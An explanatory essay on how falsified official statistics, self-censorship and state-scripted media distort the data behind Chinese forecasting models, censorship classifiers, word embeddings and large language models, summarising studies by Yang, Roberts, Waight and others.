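China judged cities on clean air too. Chen, Jin and colleagues describe the rule in *Gaming in Air Pollution Data*. A day counted as a "blue sky day" if the city's air pollution index was 100 or lower. From 2003, a city needed at least 80 percent blue sky days to qualify for a national award, and in 2007 the government raised this to 85 percent. A city could therefore miss out on the award because of a reading of 101, although the air was practically the same as at 100.

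If cities don't manipulate their data, readings just below the cut-off should be about as common as readings just above it. In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2013) tested this on daily pollution reports from 2001 to 2010. About half of the cities reported levels of PM10, a coarser airborne particle, with a suspicious break at the cut-off. The dubious reports tended to fall on days when an anomaly was hardest to detect. The test would miss a city that lowered every reading by a fifth, because this would create no break. It could also wrongly flag a city that closed its factories whenever the index approached 100.

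Starting around 2012, the government replaced reports from local officials with automatic monitors that sent their readings directly to Beijing. Cities made the switch on different dates, which allowed Greenstone, He and colleagues to compare reported pollution just before and just after each switch. They covered 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities, according to the American Economic Association. Reported PM10 rose by about 35 percent immediately and stayed up. Satellites detected no change in the air, so the change must have been in the reporting. Richer cities were less likely to have underreported, and heavily polluted ones were more likely to, whereas a difference between the old and new instruments would probably have caused a similar jump everywhere. The old figures had also misled the public. Once the monitors were running, online searches for face masks tripled and those for air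 filters rose by 20 percent.

Automatic measurement removed much of the falsification because officials with a stake in the numbers no longer recorded them. Officials could still interfere with the air around the monitors. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) describes the arrest of five environmental officials in Xi'an who had, among other things, stuffed cotton yarn into the monitors. But sabotaging a machine takes more effort than writing down a lower number, and it leaves evidence.

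The bureau tried something similar for growth in 2012, when it had firms enter their figures in a central online database instead of giving them to local statisticians. On Dollar's reading, reported growth was still about a percentage point too high in the years that followed. No sensor measures a province's output, and although computers transmitted the firms' figures automatically, people still made them up, and local officials could pressure the firms. The rewards an AI developer gives for math and code resemble the air monitors because the answers can be checked, while an army officer's report that his unit is ready resembles the old growth figures.

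### Complaints that stop on the way up

Citizens can expose false figures and the officials behind them, as long as someone passes their complaints on. Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen compared internal messages from a Chinese monitoring agency to higher officials with complaints that citizens had posted publicly online. The agency systematically hid complaints of corruption from its superiors when they implicated lower-level officials or people tied to those officials by patronage. It mostly did this by leaving the wrongdoing out of its reports, rather than by deleting or altering the complaints, so a superior who read only the reports would not have known about it. Complainants have good reason to be honest, as Dimitrov points out, but this doesn't help a superior if the people who summarise the complaints have no such reason.

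Public complaints may still limit how much officials falsify statistics. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared reported output with night-time light in 292 Chinese cities from 2011 to 2019, and found that cities overstated growth by 2.3 percentage points on average. After city governments began publishing economic news on the messaging platform WeChat during this period, exaggeration fell in cities where people often sued the government or wrote on its message boards, and rose in cities where people rarely did. Posts with specific data were associated with less exaggeration, and purely promotional posts with more, which suggests that officials were more careful when residents could check the numbers.

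Joining WeChat reduced cities' exaggeration by only about half a point on average, and the effect was only weakly significant. A second method, meant to separate cause from coincidence, puts the reduction at 3 points, which is more than the whole average exaggeration, so the size of the effect is doubtful. Wang and colleagues also looked at sulphur dioxide, which cities misreport too but don't have to post about. WeChat made no clear difference there. If the cities that joined had simply been more honest, their pollution reports would probably have been better too.

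### New penalties and missing series

Until 2020, local governments calculated their own output separately from the national figure. The national bureau has since brought both calculations into a unified system. *《统计改革发展“十五五”规划》发布* (Wang, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describes a plan to consolidate that change by 2030. The unified system removes one opportunity for local governments to cheat, although the bureau still depends on what firms report.

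The government has also raised the penalties. Yang Zekun's *Statistical manipulation gets stricter supervision* (2024) reports that the Communist Party made statistical fraud a breach of party discipline in December 2023. According to the South China Morning Post, the bureau's director, Kang Yi, complained of "persistent data fabrication" and of how lightly offenders were punished. In September 2024 the legislature amended the Statistics Law. Xinhua's *China's statistics law amendments to prevent data fraud* (2024) says the changes are meant to clarify who is responsible for preventing and punishing fraud. Article 12 of the National People's Congress' *Statistics Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2024)* (2024) forbids using false statistics to gain a promotion.

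Falsification has continued since the amendment. In December 2025 the front page of the *People's Daily* quoted Xi Jinping telling local officials to stop inflating growth to win promotion. The following June, *Just how far are China's local officials going in falsifying performance data?* (Wei, 2026) reported new cases and called them the clearest examples yet of what a Party campaign on officials' performance was meant to stop. Firms also face tougher rules, in force since 1 December 2026. The bureau now publicly names seriously dishonest firms for one to three years, instead of one, and they must wait a full year before applying to restore their standing (Wang, 2026, *我国进一步完善统计严重失信企业信息公示制度*).

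These measures show that Beijing wants accurate figures from below, but it is less keen to let outsiders check them. Chen and colleagues note that after 2007 the bureau restricted access to the survey of industrial firms that researchers had relied on. In May 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials had stopped publishing hundreds of statistics, including figures on land sales and foreign investment. Withdrawing one series may make it harder to detect false figures in another. Rhodium could question the investment figures for 2025 only because the bureau still published two of them.

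### A forecasting model trained on inflated figures

Suppose a ministry wants to predict each province's growth from its electricity use, and output actually grows by 0.8 percent for every 1 percent growth in electricity use. If officials overstate growth by 35 percent, Martinez's average for autocracies, reported growth will be 0.8 × 1.35 = 1.08 times the growth in electricity use, and a model trained on the reports will learn that ratio.

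| Growth in electricity use | True growth | Reported growth | Model's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 8.0% | 10.8% | 10.8% |

The engineers test the model on reports from years they left out of its training. It predicts these reports perfectly, so they record an error of zero, but when electricity grows at 5 percent, its forecast is 1.4 points above actual growth. More data of the same kind won't help, because the engineers can't use it to tell growth from exaggeration.

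The problem is worse if only half of the provinces exaggerate. A model that can't distinguish them from the honest ones will learn a multiplier about halfway between the two groups, 0.94, and will forecast 4.7 percent growth everywhere when electricity grows at 5 percent. An honest province that reports 4.0 percent will then seem to have fallen short, while a dishonest one that reports 5.4 percent will seem to have done very well. If the ministry promotes officials who beat the forecast, it will promote those who exaggerated.

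A switch to honest reporting can also cause the model to err. If Beijing takes over the counting in a province that has been overstating its growth, the reported rate drops from 5.4 to 4.0 percent, and the ministry mistakes the correction for a slump.

The ministry could train the model only on figures from before the exaggeration began, as Chen and colleagues did when they stopped at 2008. This works if the early figures were sound and the economy still uses electricity in the same way, which becomes doubtful as services grow. The ministry could also use a model to look for fraud. In *Informal Institutions and Authoritarian Information Systems*, Jiang and Wallace (2017) estimated a plausible growth rate with a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees. They used the gap between the estimated and reported rates as a measure of falsification. The government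 once planned to use AI against false statistics, according to Leng's *China plans to tackle fraudulent data with harsh new penalties*. But a model trained on inflated reports can only find provinces that exaggerate more than the others, because the usual exaggeration is part of its baseline.

### Which AI systems depend on these figures

The risk is greatest for systems that take official statistics as direct inputs, such as economic forecasts and programs that divide grants or inspectors among districts. The evidence that these systems are harmed is indirect, since the economists measured errors in the figures and not in any program's decisions. An agency can protect itself by using electricity, tax or satellite data, as the economists did.

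Credit models fall somewhere in between. A bank sees whether its borrowers repay, so it has a good check on loans it has already made. It has less evidence about a new loan to a local government, and may compare the government's debt with local output. Inflated output figures make the debt look lighter. Xiong found that the provinces that exaggerated their output most also tended to have the most debt relative to output, so a model that used the reported figures would underestimate the risk where it was probably greatest.

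General language models hardly depend on these figures. Growth statistics make up a tiny part of their training data, and a false one has no effect on how well a model writes a program or translates a letter. If someone asks how fast China grew in 2025, a Chinese or American chatbot will probably answer 5.0 percent, because the official number appears on many more pages than Rhodium's. False growth figures therefore don't put Chinese developers at a particular disadvantage. Foreign analysts may even be worse off, since they can't see the firm-level data that the National Bureau of Statistics uses to correct what the provinces report.

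## A censorship model trained on Weibo posts

Users of Chinese social media can distort data by keeping their opinions to themselves. This is harder to measure than Chinese officials' exaggeration of growth figures, because platforms have no record of the posts that people decided not to write. In the most direct test of the dictator's dilemma on an AI system, the political scientist Eddie Yang examined whether this self-censorship makes software worse at recognising political speech.

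### Yang's experiment

An early version of the study, Yang's *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma* (2023), already contained the main results, and Yang presented it again in 2025 as *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. According to Farrell, Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, with a political-sensitivity model from an unnamed Chinese social media company. This let him study a model close to what real censors use.

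Yang found that the software became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, and that the loss was larger during political crises. Adding more posts from the same censored platform hardly helped, but adding Chinese speakers' Twitter posts on similar subjects helped significantly.

Yang's abstracts give the direction of each result but not its size. They are consistent with a fall in accuracy from 95 to 94 percent, which a working censor would hardly notice, or with a fall from 95 to 70. The abstracts also don't explain how Yang measured existing censorship, which matters a lot. If he compared topics, for instance, the most heavily censored ones are probably also those on which people write in puns and irony, which are hard for any software to interpret. The contrast between the two kinds of added data is better evidence for his explanation, because if the topics were simply difficult,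 posts from Twitter should have helped about as little as posts from Weibo did.

Yang may also have used the company's scores to decide which answers were right. If so, he measured accuracy against a model that had probably learned from censored posts itself. That model would have made some of the same mistakes as the software he was testing, so the real loss would be larger than the one he measured.

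### How silence gets into the training data

Suppose 1,000 people have an opinion about a new policy and 100 of them are critical. If everyone posts once, 10 percent of the posts are critical. If 80 of the critics stay silent, only 20 of the remaining 920 posts are critical, or about 2 percent.

A model that learns from these posts will underestimate how likely any new post is to be critical. For example, a phrase might be ten times as common in critical posts as in other posts. If no critics had stayed silent, the odds that a post is critical would start at 100 to 900, and the phrase would raise them to 1,000 to 900, a probability of 53 percent. With the silent critics missing, the odds start at 20 to 900 and rise to only 200 to 900, or 18 percent. Software that deletes everything above 50 percent would delete the post in the first case but not the second.

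An engineer could correct for this by lowering the probability threshold for deleting a post, but would need to know how many critics had kept quiet. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) makes the general point that a classifier can cope with distorted text if its designers know the rates of distortion. A platform can, however, count the posts it deletes and keep them as training examples of what a censor thought sensitive. *Linguistic Fingerprints of Internet Censorship* (2020) describes a classifier built from censored and surviving Weibo posts that contained sensitive keywords. It predicted censorship significantly better than non-expert humans. So deletion by itself may do little harm to the censor's own software, although it deprives everyone else of the text.

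Self-censorship is the bigger problem because posts that were never written can't be counted. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 526 Weibo users about how and why they censor themselves when they post, repost and comment. A platform could run similar surveys to estimate how much is missing, but someone who is afraid to post may also be afraid to answer truthfully. Some critics will also post praise they don't mean, which is known as preference falsification.

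The 20 critics who still post are also unlikely to be typical of the 100. They may be unusually brave, or good at phrasing complaints to get past the filter. The other 80 would have written different things, and may write them in a crisis. If the software catches 18 of the 20 familiar posts but only 24 of the 80 unfamiliar ones, its success rate falls from 90 percent in quiet times to 42 percent in the crisis. Training it on ten times as many posts from quiet times would add more guarded criticism, for 200 examples in total, but still almost none of what the other 80 would write. Chinese speakers on Twitter have less reason to hold back, so their posts may resemble those missing examples.

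Molly Roberts gave Truex much the same explanation of the crisis result. Yang says that people "reveal their true preferences" in a crisis, and a reader of Farrell's essay objected that revolutionary periods don't reliably bring out true opinions. But the software will perform poorly on new posts that differ from the old ones, whether or not the new posts are sincere.

Part of the crisis effect may come from new vocabulary rather than fear. A crisis brings new names, places and slogans, and software trained on last year's posts would do worse on them in any country. Separating the two causes would require running the same test on an uncensored platform to see how much accuracy falls there.

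### Borrowing speech from abroad

The Twitter result supports the claim by Yang and Roberts that text from democracies can help autocracies build tools of repression.

Law is more doubtful. In a March 2026 essay published by the Carnegie Endowment, he argues that foreign posts are only partly useful because political talk on Weibo and WeChat differs so much from talk on Western platforms. He cites simulations in which foreign posts did not make up for the bias in domestic data. This is compatible with Yang's result, because foreign posts could improve the software a good deal and still leave it worse than honest domestic posts would. Law adds that a government can't easily pay foreign workers to write or label the missing examples, since they wouldn't understand the slang.

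Law also advises Chinese citizens on Western platforms to write as plainly as possible, so that the state can't collect their code words and train its software on them. But if Yang is right, following this advice would make the software better at recognising open dissent, because it would supply the plain criticism that Chinese platforms lack, while they already have plenty of puns.

### What platforms do besides training a model

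A real platform doesn't depend on one model. In *Service-Level Censorship*, Batke and Edelson describe a system in which software removes posts that contain banned keywords or passes them to human reviewers. Some words are sensitive only in combination. A censorship worker said in an interview that "concentration camp" isn't sensitive until it appears with "Xinjiang". Platforms have also learned to detect some of the tricks people use to evade censorship. In 2015, posts that replaced a banned word with a homophone stayed online three times as long as similar undisguised posts. By 2021, Baidu and Tencent were checking for homophones, and the trick had largely stopped working.

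Keyword lists need no training examples, so a company can respond to a new subject as soon as one employee notices it. Law gives a case from September 2025, when a microphone at a military parade picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Chinese platforms soon suppressed the subject, and a WeChat user found that his joke about immortality never reached his colleague. Presumably someone added a few words to a list, since there was hardly time to train a model on jokes about the conversation.

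The system still relies heavily on people. Batke and Edelson cite a count of more than 1.7 million job advertisements for censorship-related work between 2015 and 2022. The researchers who counted them found no evidence that advances in text or image analysis had much effect on hiring. The worker quoted above said that machines can handle only obvious content, while people notice subtleties. This is consistent with Yang's account, but people would be better than machines at recognizing irony even without censorship.

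The state has also found a way to test the platforms without waiting for dissidents to post. In 2020 China's internet regulator hired an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to build a system that automatically posts forbidden material on commercial platforms and records how they respond. Nobody risks punishment for these test posts, so the regulator learns about failures that frightened users would never expose. But it can only test for kinds of dissent that its contractors have thought of.

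Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, examined an automated censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company developed and sells. Using several real datasets, they compared its decisions with those of human censors, tested how well it handled disguised keywords, and checked whether it treated collective action differently from other political threats. They found a notable gap between the system and the human censors. In their view, its main strength is profiling users and categorising information on a large scale, which supports other forms of control.

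Silence could produce a gap like this by leaving the system with too few examples, but there are other possible causes. Different companies draw up different lists of banned words, so human censors at two companies would also disagree. Batke and Edelson cite research by Blake Miller, who studied censored posts and internal logs from Weibo and found that platforms sometimes ignore state directives because lively content keeps users engaged. A human censor may therefore leave a post up to serve the company's commercial interests, in which case a machine that deletes the post has made no error from the government's point of view.

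Profiling may also reduce the need to understand posts. Mary Gallagher and Miller found that when platforms report users to the authorities, the subject of a post matters less than who wrote it and how many people are sharing it. Software can count shares without being trained on examples of dissent, so it may detect a protest spreading even if it can't identify what the protest is about.

### Language models that follow written instructions

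Yang presented his first results in April 2023, using a model that only scored sensitivity. A general language model can instead follow a written description of what the censor wants, and may need few or no local examples.

In early 2025 Marc Hofer of the newsletter NetAskari found a large collection of Chinese articles on an unsecured server linked to Baidu. According to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025), the collection is 300 gigabytes and contains 133,000 pieces of content and instructions. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at Berkeley, said that a language model trained on such instructions would make information control much more efficient and fine-grained.

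According to China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025), the collection consisted of articles that had not yet been labelled, so it was not a set of labelled examples for training a censor. Each article came with the same instruction for a language model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator" and put the article into one of 38 categories. The categories ranged from everyday subjects such as sports and culture to politically sensitive ones, and the three with the highest priority were military news, social developments and current affairs. When China Media Project gave Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot the instruction and an article, the chatbot returned one of the listed categories in a format that other software could read.

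So a general chatbot could do the task from the instruction alone, without learning from a separate set of dissenting posts. This is the best evidence that Yang's problem may be shrinking, but the task was rather easy. Sorting articles by subject doesn't require a model to recognise criticism, because a report about a jailed official belongs under the same heading whether or not its author approves. Even so, articles on officials sentenced for corruption appeared in two different categories. Nobody has confirmed who made the collection or what it was for, and China Media Project examined only a small part of it.

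Instructions also exist for harder judgements. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that a 2022 manual for Weibo's censors treats the Tiananmen massacre as sensitive. A company could give a language model the same manual it gives new employees. The model would apply it using what it learned about Tiananmen during pretraining, much of it perhaps from foreign text.

This works only if the model learned about Tiananmen. *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that developers who leave unwanted documents out of a training corpus also weaken the model's ability to recognise such documents later. Roberts raised a similar worry with Truex, that a government relying on its own AI may find that the AI "doesn't do politics very well". A company could avoid the problem by keeping a less censored model for its moderators and giving the public a more censored one,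 at some expense and perhaps some political risk.

Protests without words are even harder to detect. In November 2022 people in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest Covid restrictions, and Law writes that the government can be slow to respond to such new forms of dissent. A model trained on every banned text in Chinese might still fail to flag a photograph of blank paper. But once a moderator understood what the paper meant, he could add a sentence about it to a language model's instructions, whereas engineers would have to collect examples to retrain a model like the one Yang studied. Language models may therefore shorten the time that a new form of protest goes uncensored, even if they can't eliminate it. Researchers could measure the reduction by repeating Yang's crisis test with a current language model.

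### The threshold argument

Besides scarce examples, the choice of threshold also causes a censor to make mistakes. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that any system that predicts who or what is dangerous has to use a threshold. If the government sets it low, the system flags many harmless people, but if the government raises it, the system misses real opponents. They call this the "autocrat's calibration dilemma" and think better AI can't remove it.

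Their main example is a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it classifies 99 percent of the threats and 99 percent of everyone else correctly, it will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. About one in a thousand of the people flagged is a threat. The police can investigate the innocent people and make enemies of them, or ignore the alerts and leave the system unused. Raising the threshold could reduce the number of innocent people flagged to, say, 500, but the system might then miss half of the threats.

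This argument doesn't depend on fear or censorship, so it isn't part of the dictator's dilemma. It would hold even if all million people had been perfectly honest, and doctors in democracies face the same arithmetic when they screen healthy people for a rare disease. Anastasopoulos and Lian add two problems that are part of the dilemma: citizens change their behaviour to avoid detection, and local officials may hide alerts to make their area look calm or inflate them to look vigilant.

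False alarms are also much less of a problem for posts than for people. In the earlier example, 20 of the 920 posts were critical. Software that is 99 percent accurate would flag nearly all of these and about nine harmless ones, so about two out of three flags would be right. Mistakes also do less harm, since losing a post rarely angers people as much as losing their freedom. Batke and Edelson report that a frontline censor at a large search engine checks more than 10,000 items a day, so one employee could review 10,000 false alarms about posts in a day, while no police officer could investigate 10,000 people in that time.

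Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they write that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach". Some trade-off will always remain, but it can become small. If the system in their example were right 99.999 percent of the time, it would flag ten innocent people along with the ten threats, and the police could easily check all twenty. But a government may not be able to build anything that accurate when the people it wants to find are few and careful. Yang's result supports Anastasopoulos and Lian's conclusion better than their arithmetic does, because it gives a reason why accuracy might stop improving.

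False alarms also matter to a government only if they harm its interests. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite Covid health codes, which could confine people to their homes because of a colour on their phones, as an example of errors that built up public anger. But in their most striking case, from Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. That was deliberate abuse, which no threshold would have prevented. In Xinjiang, early versions of a policing system wrongly classified some people as high risk, and *The party's AI* (2025), from the Australian research institute ASPI, recounts that police had orders to follow the system without question. A government that is willing to detain innocent members of a minority can set a very low threshold and accept the false alarms.

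### From censorship software to other AI

Few other AI systems have to learn about the very subject people avoid, from users who know that censors are reading. Facial recognition is a useful comparison because it also serves repression. In *AI-tocracy* (an earlier work with the same title as Cao, Li and Yue's), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined Chinese procurement contracts with data on unrest since the early 2010s. They found that local unrest led governments to buy more facial-recognition AI, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. In a 2021 talk on the same project, also titled *AI-tocracy*, the economist David Yang added that firms with such contracts also innovated more for commercial customers. Facial-recognition software can learn to distinguish faces by training on images of anyone, including people who keep their opinions to themselves, so it would not be held back by a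 shortage of dissidents in China, a possibility Truex raised. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects.

A coding assistant or a translation program resembles Yang's case even less, since few of the people who wrote its training text had anything to hide. Batke and Edelson consider it safe to say that censorship during training is no longer a concern for the quality of Chinese language models, because the models perform well. That is reasonable for most tasks, although a model that performs well overall could still have lost quality on subjects that few tests cover. Yang's experiment doesn't contradict their view, because he measured how well software recognises sensitive speech, which is very little evidence of how well a model proves a theorem.

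His mechanism could still affect software unrelated to censorship if it learns from reports that people are afraid to make. Suppose a company trains a program to spot workplace harassment, using complaints from employees who expect to be fired for complaining about a manager. The program will learn mostly about harassment by peers and miss much of the harassment by managers. This could happen in a democracy as easily as in China.

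## Censored encyclopedias and state news in training text

Software built to detect dissent has to be trained on politics, while most other language software picks up political content incidentally from whatever text its developers could get. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) was an early test of whether censored text changes such software.

Yang and Roberts compared two Chinese-language encyclopedias, Chinese Wikipedia and Baidu Baike. The Chinese government has blocked Chinese Wikipedia completely since May 2015, and did so on and off before that. Baidu Baike, owned by the search company Baidu, reviews every edit before publishing it and requires editors to register their real names. On sensitive pages, such as those about national leaders, it accepts only government outlets like Xinhua as sources. It has no page on the "June 4th Incident" of 1989, and when Yang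 and Roberts tried to create one under a similar name, the site returned an error.

Blocking Wikipedia also made it smaller. Yang and Roberts cite research finding that after a block in 2005, even people outside China wrote less for Chinese Wikipedia because they had lost readers. By 2019 Baidu Baike had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia. A developer who wanted a lot of Chinese text therefore had a good reason to choose the censored encyclopedia.

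### How the two encyclopedias treat "democracy"

Language software of that time often started from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists, so "purse" is closer to "handbag" than to "airplane". Yang and Roberts reused embeddings that other researchers had already trained on each encyclopedia with the same algorithm.

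To find out whether a word has good or bad associations, they used the cosine of the angle between two words' lists. It is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if the words are unrelated. A word's score is

(its average cosine with a set of positive words) − (its average cosine with a set of negative words)

The table shows how this works for "democracy", with invented cosines.

| Embedding | "stability" | "prosperity" | "chaos" | "decline" | Score |
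|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20 |
| Baidu Baike | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |

Democracy is closer to the good words in both encyclopedias, but less so in Baidu Baike. Yang and Roberts averaged such scores over a group of related words, subtracted Wikipedia's average from Baidu Baike's, and divided by the standard deviation of the scores to get an effect size. For example, an average gap of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.20 would give an effect size of −0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

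They did this with two sets of positive and negative words. One contrasts stability and prosperity with chaos and decline, as Party propaganda does when it compares China with Western democracies. The other comes from a general dictionary of words for praise and criticism. A negative number below means Baidu Baike is less favourable than Wikipedia.

| Group of words | Effect size, propaganda words | Effect size, general words |
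|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Collective action, such as protests | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| Historical events involving the Party | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| People the Party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the Party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

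Baidu Baike and Wikipedia differ greatly in how they portray the Party and the people it praises. For freedom and protest, the difference depends on the measure used. Baidu Baike associates them with chaos more than Wikipedia does, but is hardly more negative about them in general. Most of the results were similar when Yang and Roberts replaced Baidu Baike with the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper.

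On the general words, people the Party denounces, such as dissidents, unexpectedly seem to fare better in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia. Yang and Roberts think Baidu Baike contains too little about them for the embeddings to pick up any clear association. Of 18 such people, two thirds had more pages linking to them on Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, even though Wikipedia is much smaller. Deletion may therefore leave the software with almost no information about these people, rather than with slanted information.

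Yang and Roberts say they can't isolate the effect of censorship. The two sites have different editors, and people in Taiwan or Hong Kong might write about democracy differently from people in Beijing even without censorship. Censorship also affects who becomes an editor and what they know, so there is no uncensored version of Baidu Baike to compare with.

### The same accuracy with different mistakes

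Yang and Roberts then used the embeddings to label news headlines as positive or negative. They trained three types of classifier on the same general sample of 5,000 headlines, each once with Baidu Baike's embeddings and once with Wikipedia's. They tested the classifiers on more than 12,000 headlines that contained the politically loaded words.

With the best type of classifier, the Baidu Baike version was right 82.8 percent of the time and the Wikipedia version 81.6 percent. With the other two types, the Baidu Baike version led by about half a point. Training on the censored encyclopedia therefore changed which mistakes the software made without making it less accurate overall. The Baidu Baike versions rated headlines about freedom, democracy and protest more negatively, and headlines about the Party's heroes more positively. One of them labelled a headline about Taiwan's president hoping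 that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as negative, while the Wikipedia version and the human labellers called it positive. The Wikipedia version also made mistakes, such as rating a headline about whether freedom was to blame for cancel culture as positive when the human labellers did not.

Two classifiers can be equally accurate and still give an analyst opposite impressions of how the press covers protests. Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative headlines about protests. One classifier mislabels 30 of the positive headlines and 10 of the negative ones, while another mislabels 10 of the positive and 30 of the negative. Both are right 80 percent of the time, but the first labels 80 headlines positive and the second labels 120 positive.

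The most accurate of the three methods was less slanted on some subjects. The gap on freedom fell from 0.13 with the simplest method to 0.04 with the most accurate, but the gap on people the Party praises was 0.06 with all three. Better methods might therefore reduce some of the slant in the embeddings, but this experiment gives little reason to expect them to remove it.

### State wording in a web corpus

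Large language models have since replaced most of these systems, and they are trained on huge crawls of the web instead of one encyclopedia. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, Waight, Yang, Roberts and colleagues asked how much Chinese state text gets into such crawls and whether it changes models' output. They ran six studies and consider none of them decisive alone.

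For the first, they assembled two collections of state-coordinated media, meaning news text that the state scripts or selects, whoever publishes it. One contained 530,694 articles from commercial and Party newspapers that earlier research had traced to central government scripts. The other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. The team then looked for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus with about 189 million Chinese documents.

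The team counted two documents as a match if the cosine similarity of their five-word sequences was at least 0.2. If each document has 100 different sequences, for example, they must share at least 20. Because this threshold is fairly low, the team asked two research assistants to check a sample of pairs. Among pairs with a similarity between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant thought 86 percent involved copying and the other thought 95 percent did.

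More than 3.1 million Chinese web documents, or 1.64 percent of the total, matched state wording. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was at least twice the overall rate, ranging from 3.28 to 23.98 percent depending on the keyword. Documents about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Documents matching state wording are 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own site, but this comparison somewhat understates Wikipedia's presence because other sites copy its text. When the team used the same method to search for Wikipedia's wording, state wording was about 12 times as common.

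Only about 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known Chinese government or news site, so a developer who blocked every such site would still keep nearly nine tenths of them. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company's site, a machine manufacturer's site and a site for reading fiction. Most matches were pages that contained some official phrasing, often alongside other content, rather than full reprints.

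*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that pages from state outlets' own websites made up only 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages in a different web corpus. This is roughly consistent with the larger figure, since 12 percent of 1.64 percent is also about 0.2 percent, although the corpora and the lists of sites differ.

State outlets supply much more of the web in some smaller languages, including 17.8 percent of Uyghur pages and 7.8 percent of Belarusian ones. A high share doesn't necessarily mean a lot of propaganda. State outlets also supply 7.7 percent of pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, but the publisher there is an independent public broadcaster.

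### What commercial models have memorised

OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, don't publish their training data, so the team looked for signs of state text in their models' output. Language models memorise a little of their training text, especially passages that appear many times. The team picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced the rest, counting near copies as matches.

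The researchers tested five models, which completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases. One phrase began with a tribute to Xi Jinping's thought, and a model continued it with the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Four Confidences", as in the original. For comparison, they also tested common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web, such as the notice that a site doesn't endorse the views in articles it reprints. The models completed the state phrases at least as often.

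Official slogans were harder to guess than ordinary phrases. Waight and colleagues counted how many different endings followed the same opening words in CulturaX, and only 6 percent of the state openings always had the same ending, against 44 percent of the ordinary ones. The models had almost certainly seen the official wording in training. But a model can memorise a slogan without giving answers that agree with it, and it can learn one from a critic who quotes it.

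### Adding scripted news to a small model

Training a large commercial model twice, with and without state text, would have cost far too much, so the team continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta whose training data included very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news articles, another on articles that Chinese newspapers had written without a script, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages with the state wording removed. The team matched the two sets of news articles by topic, year and length. They then gave all three versions the same brief post-training in English so that they could answer questions.

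GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about Chinese politics with the original model's. If the extra training had no effect, each version would have given the answer more favourable to the Chinese government about half the time. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, a version did so almost 80 percent of the time. The other two sets of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

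The team also asked the models whether China is an autocracy. The original model answered yes, as did the version trained on 64,000 web pages. The version trained on 64,000 unscripted news articles answered no and described the political system as a hybrid. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that "China is a democratic country".

The difference between scripted and unscripted news is the most useful result because both came from state-controlled newspapers and covered similar subjects. It suggests that the state's wording has an effect beyond that of training on Chinese news in general. However, the articles were matched only on broad topics such as local politics, so the scripted ones may still have covered more flattering events.

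The effect in a real commercial model would probably be different, for several reasons. Llama 2 was trained on the scripted articles last, and models tend to be influenced most by recent training text, as the researchers also noted in Good Authority. It had also seen little other Chinese text to balance the articles. The effect became smaller when the team did the post-training in Chinese instead of English, and commercial models go through far more post-training. The result did hold up when the team repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, a newer model. The experiment shows that state text can cause a slant, but not how much of the slant in ChatGPT comes from state text.

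Scripted news in Chinese also changed the model's answers in other languages. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, which is also their order by how many written characters or pieces of words they share with simplified Chinese. English answers changed less. If commercial models work the same way, their answers should be more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English, which anyone can test without seeing the training data.

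### The same question in Chinese and in English

In November 2023, the team put political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated each pair of answers into a single language so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which was originally in Chinese. For questions about China, the assistants chose the Chinese answer as more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. For other questions, they chose it 52.8 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. The team had registered the experiment's design in advance.

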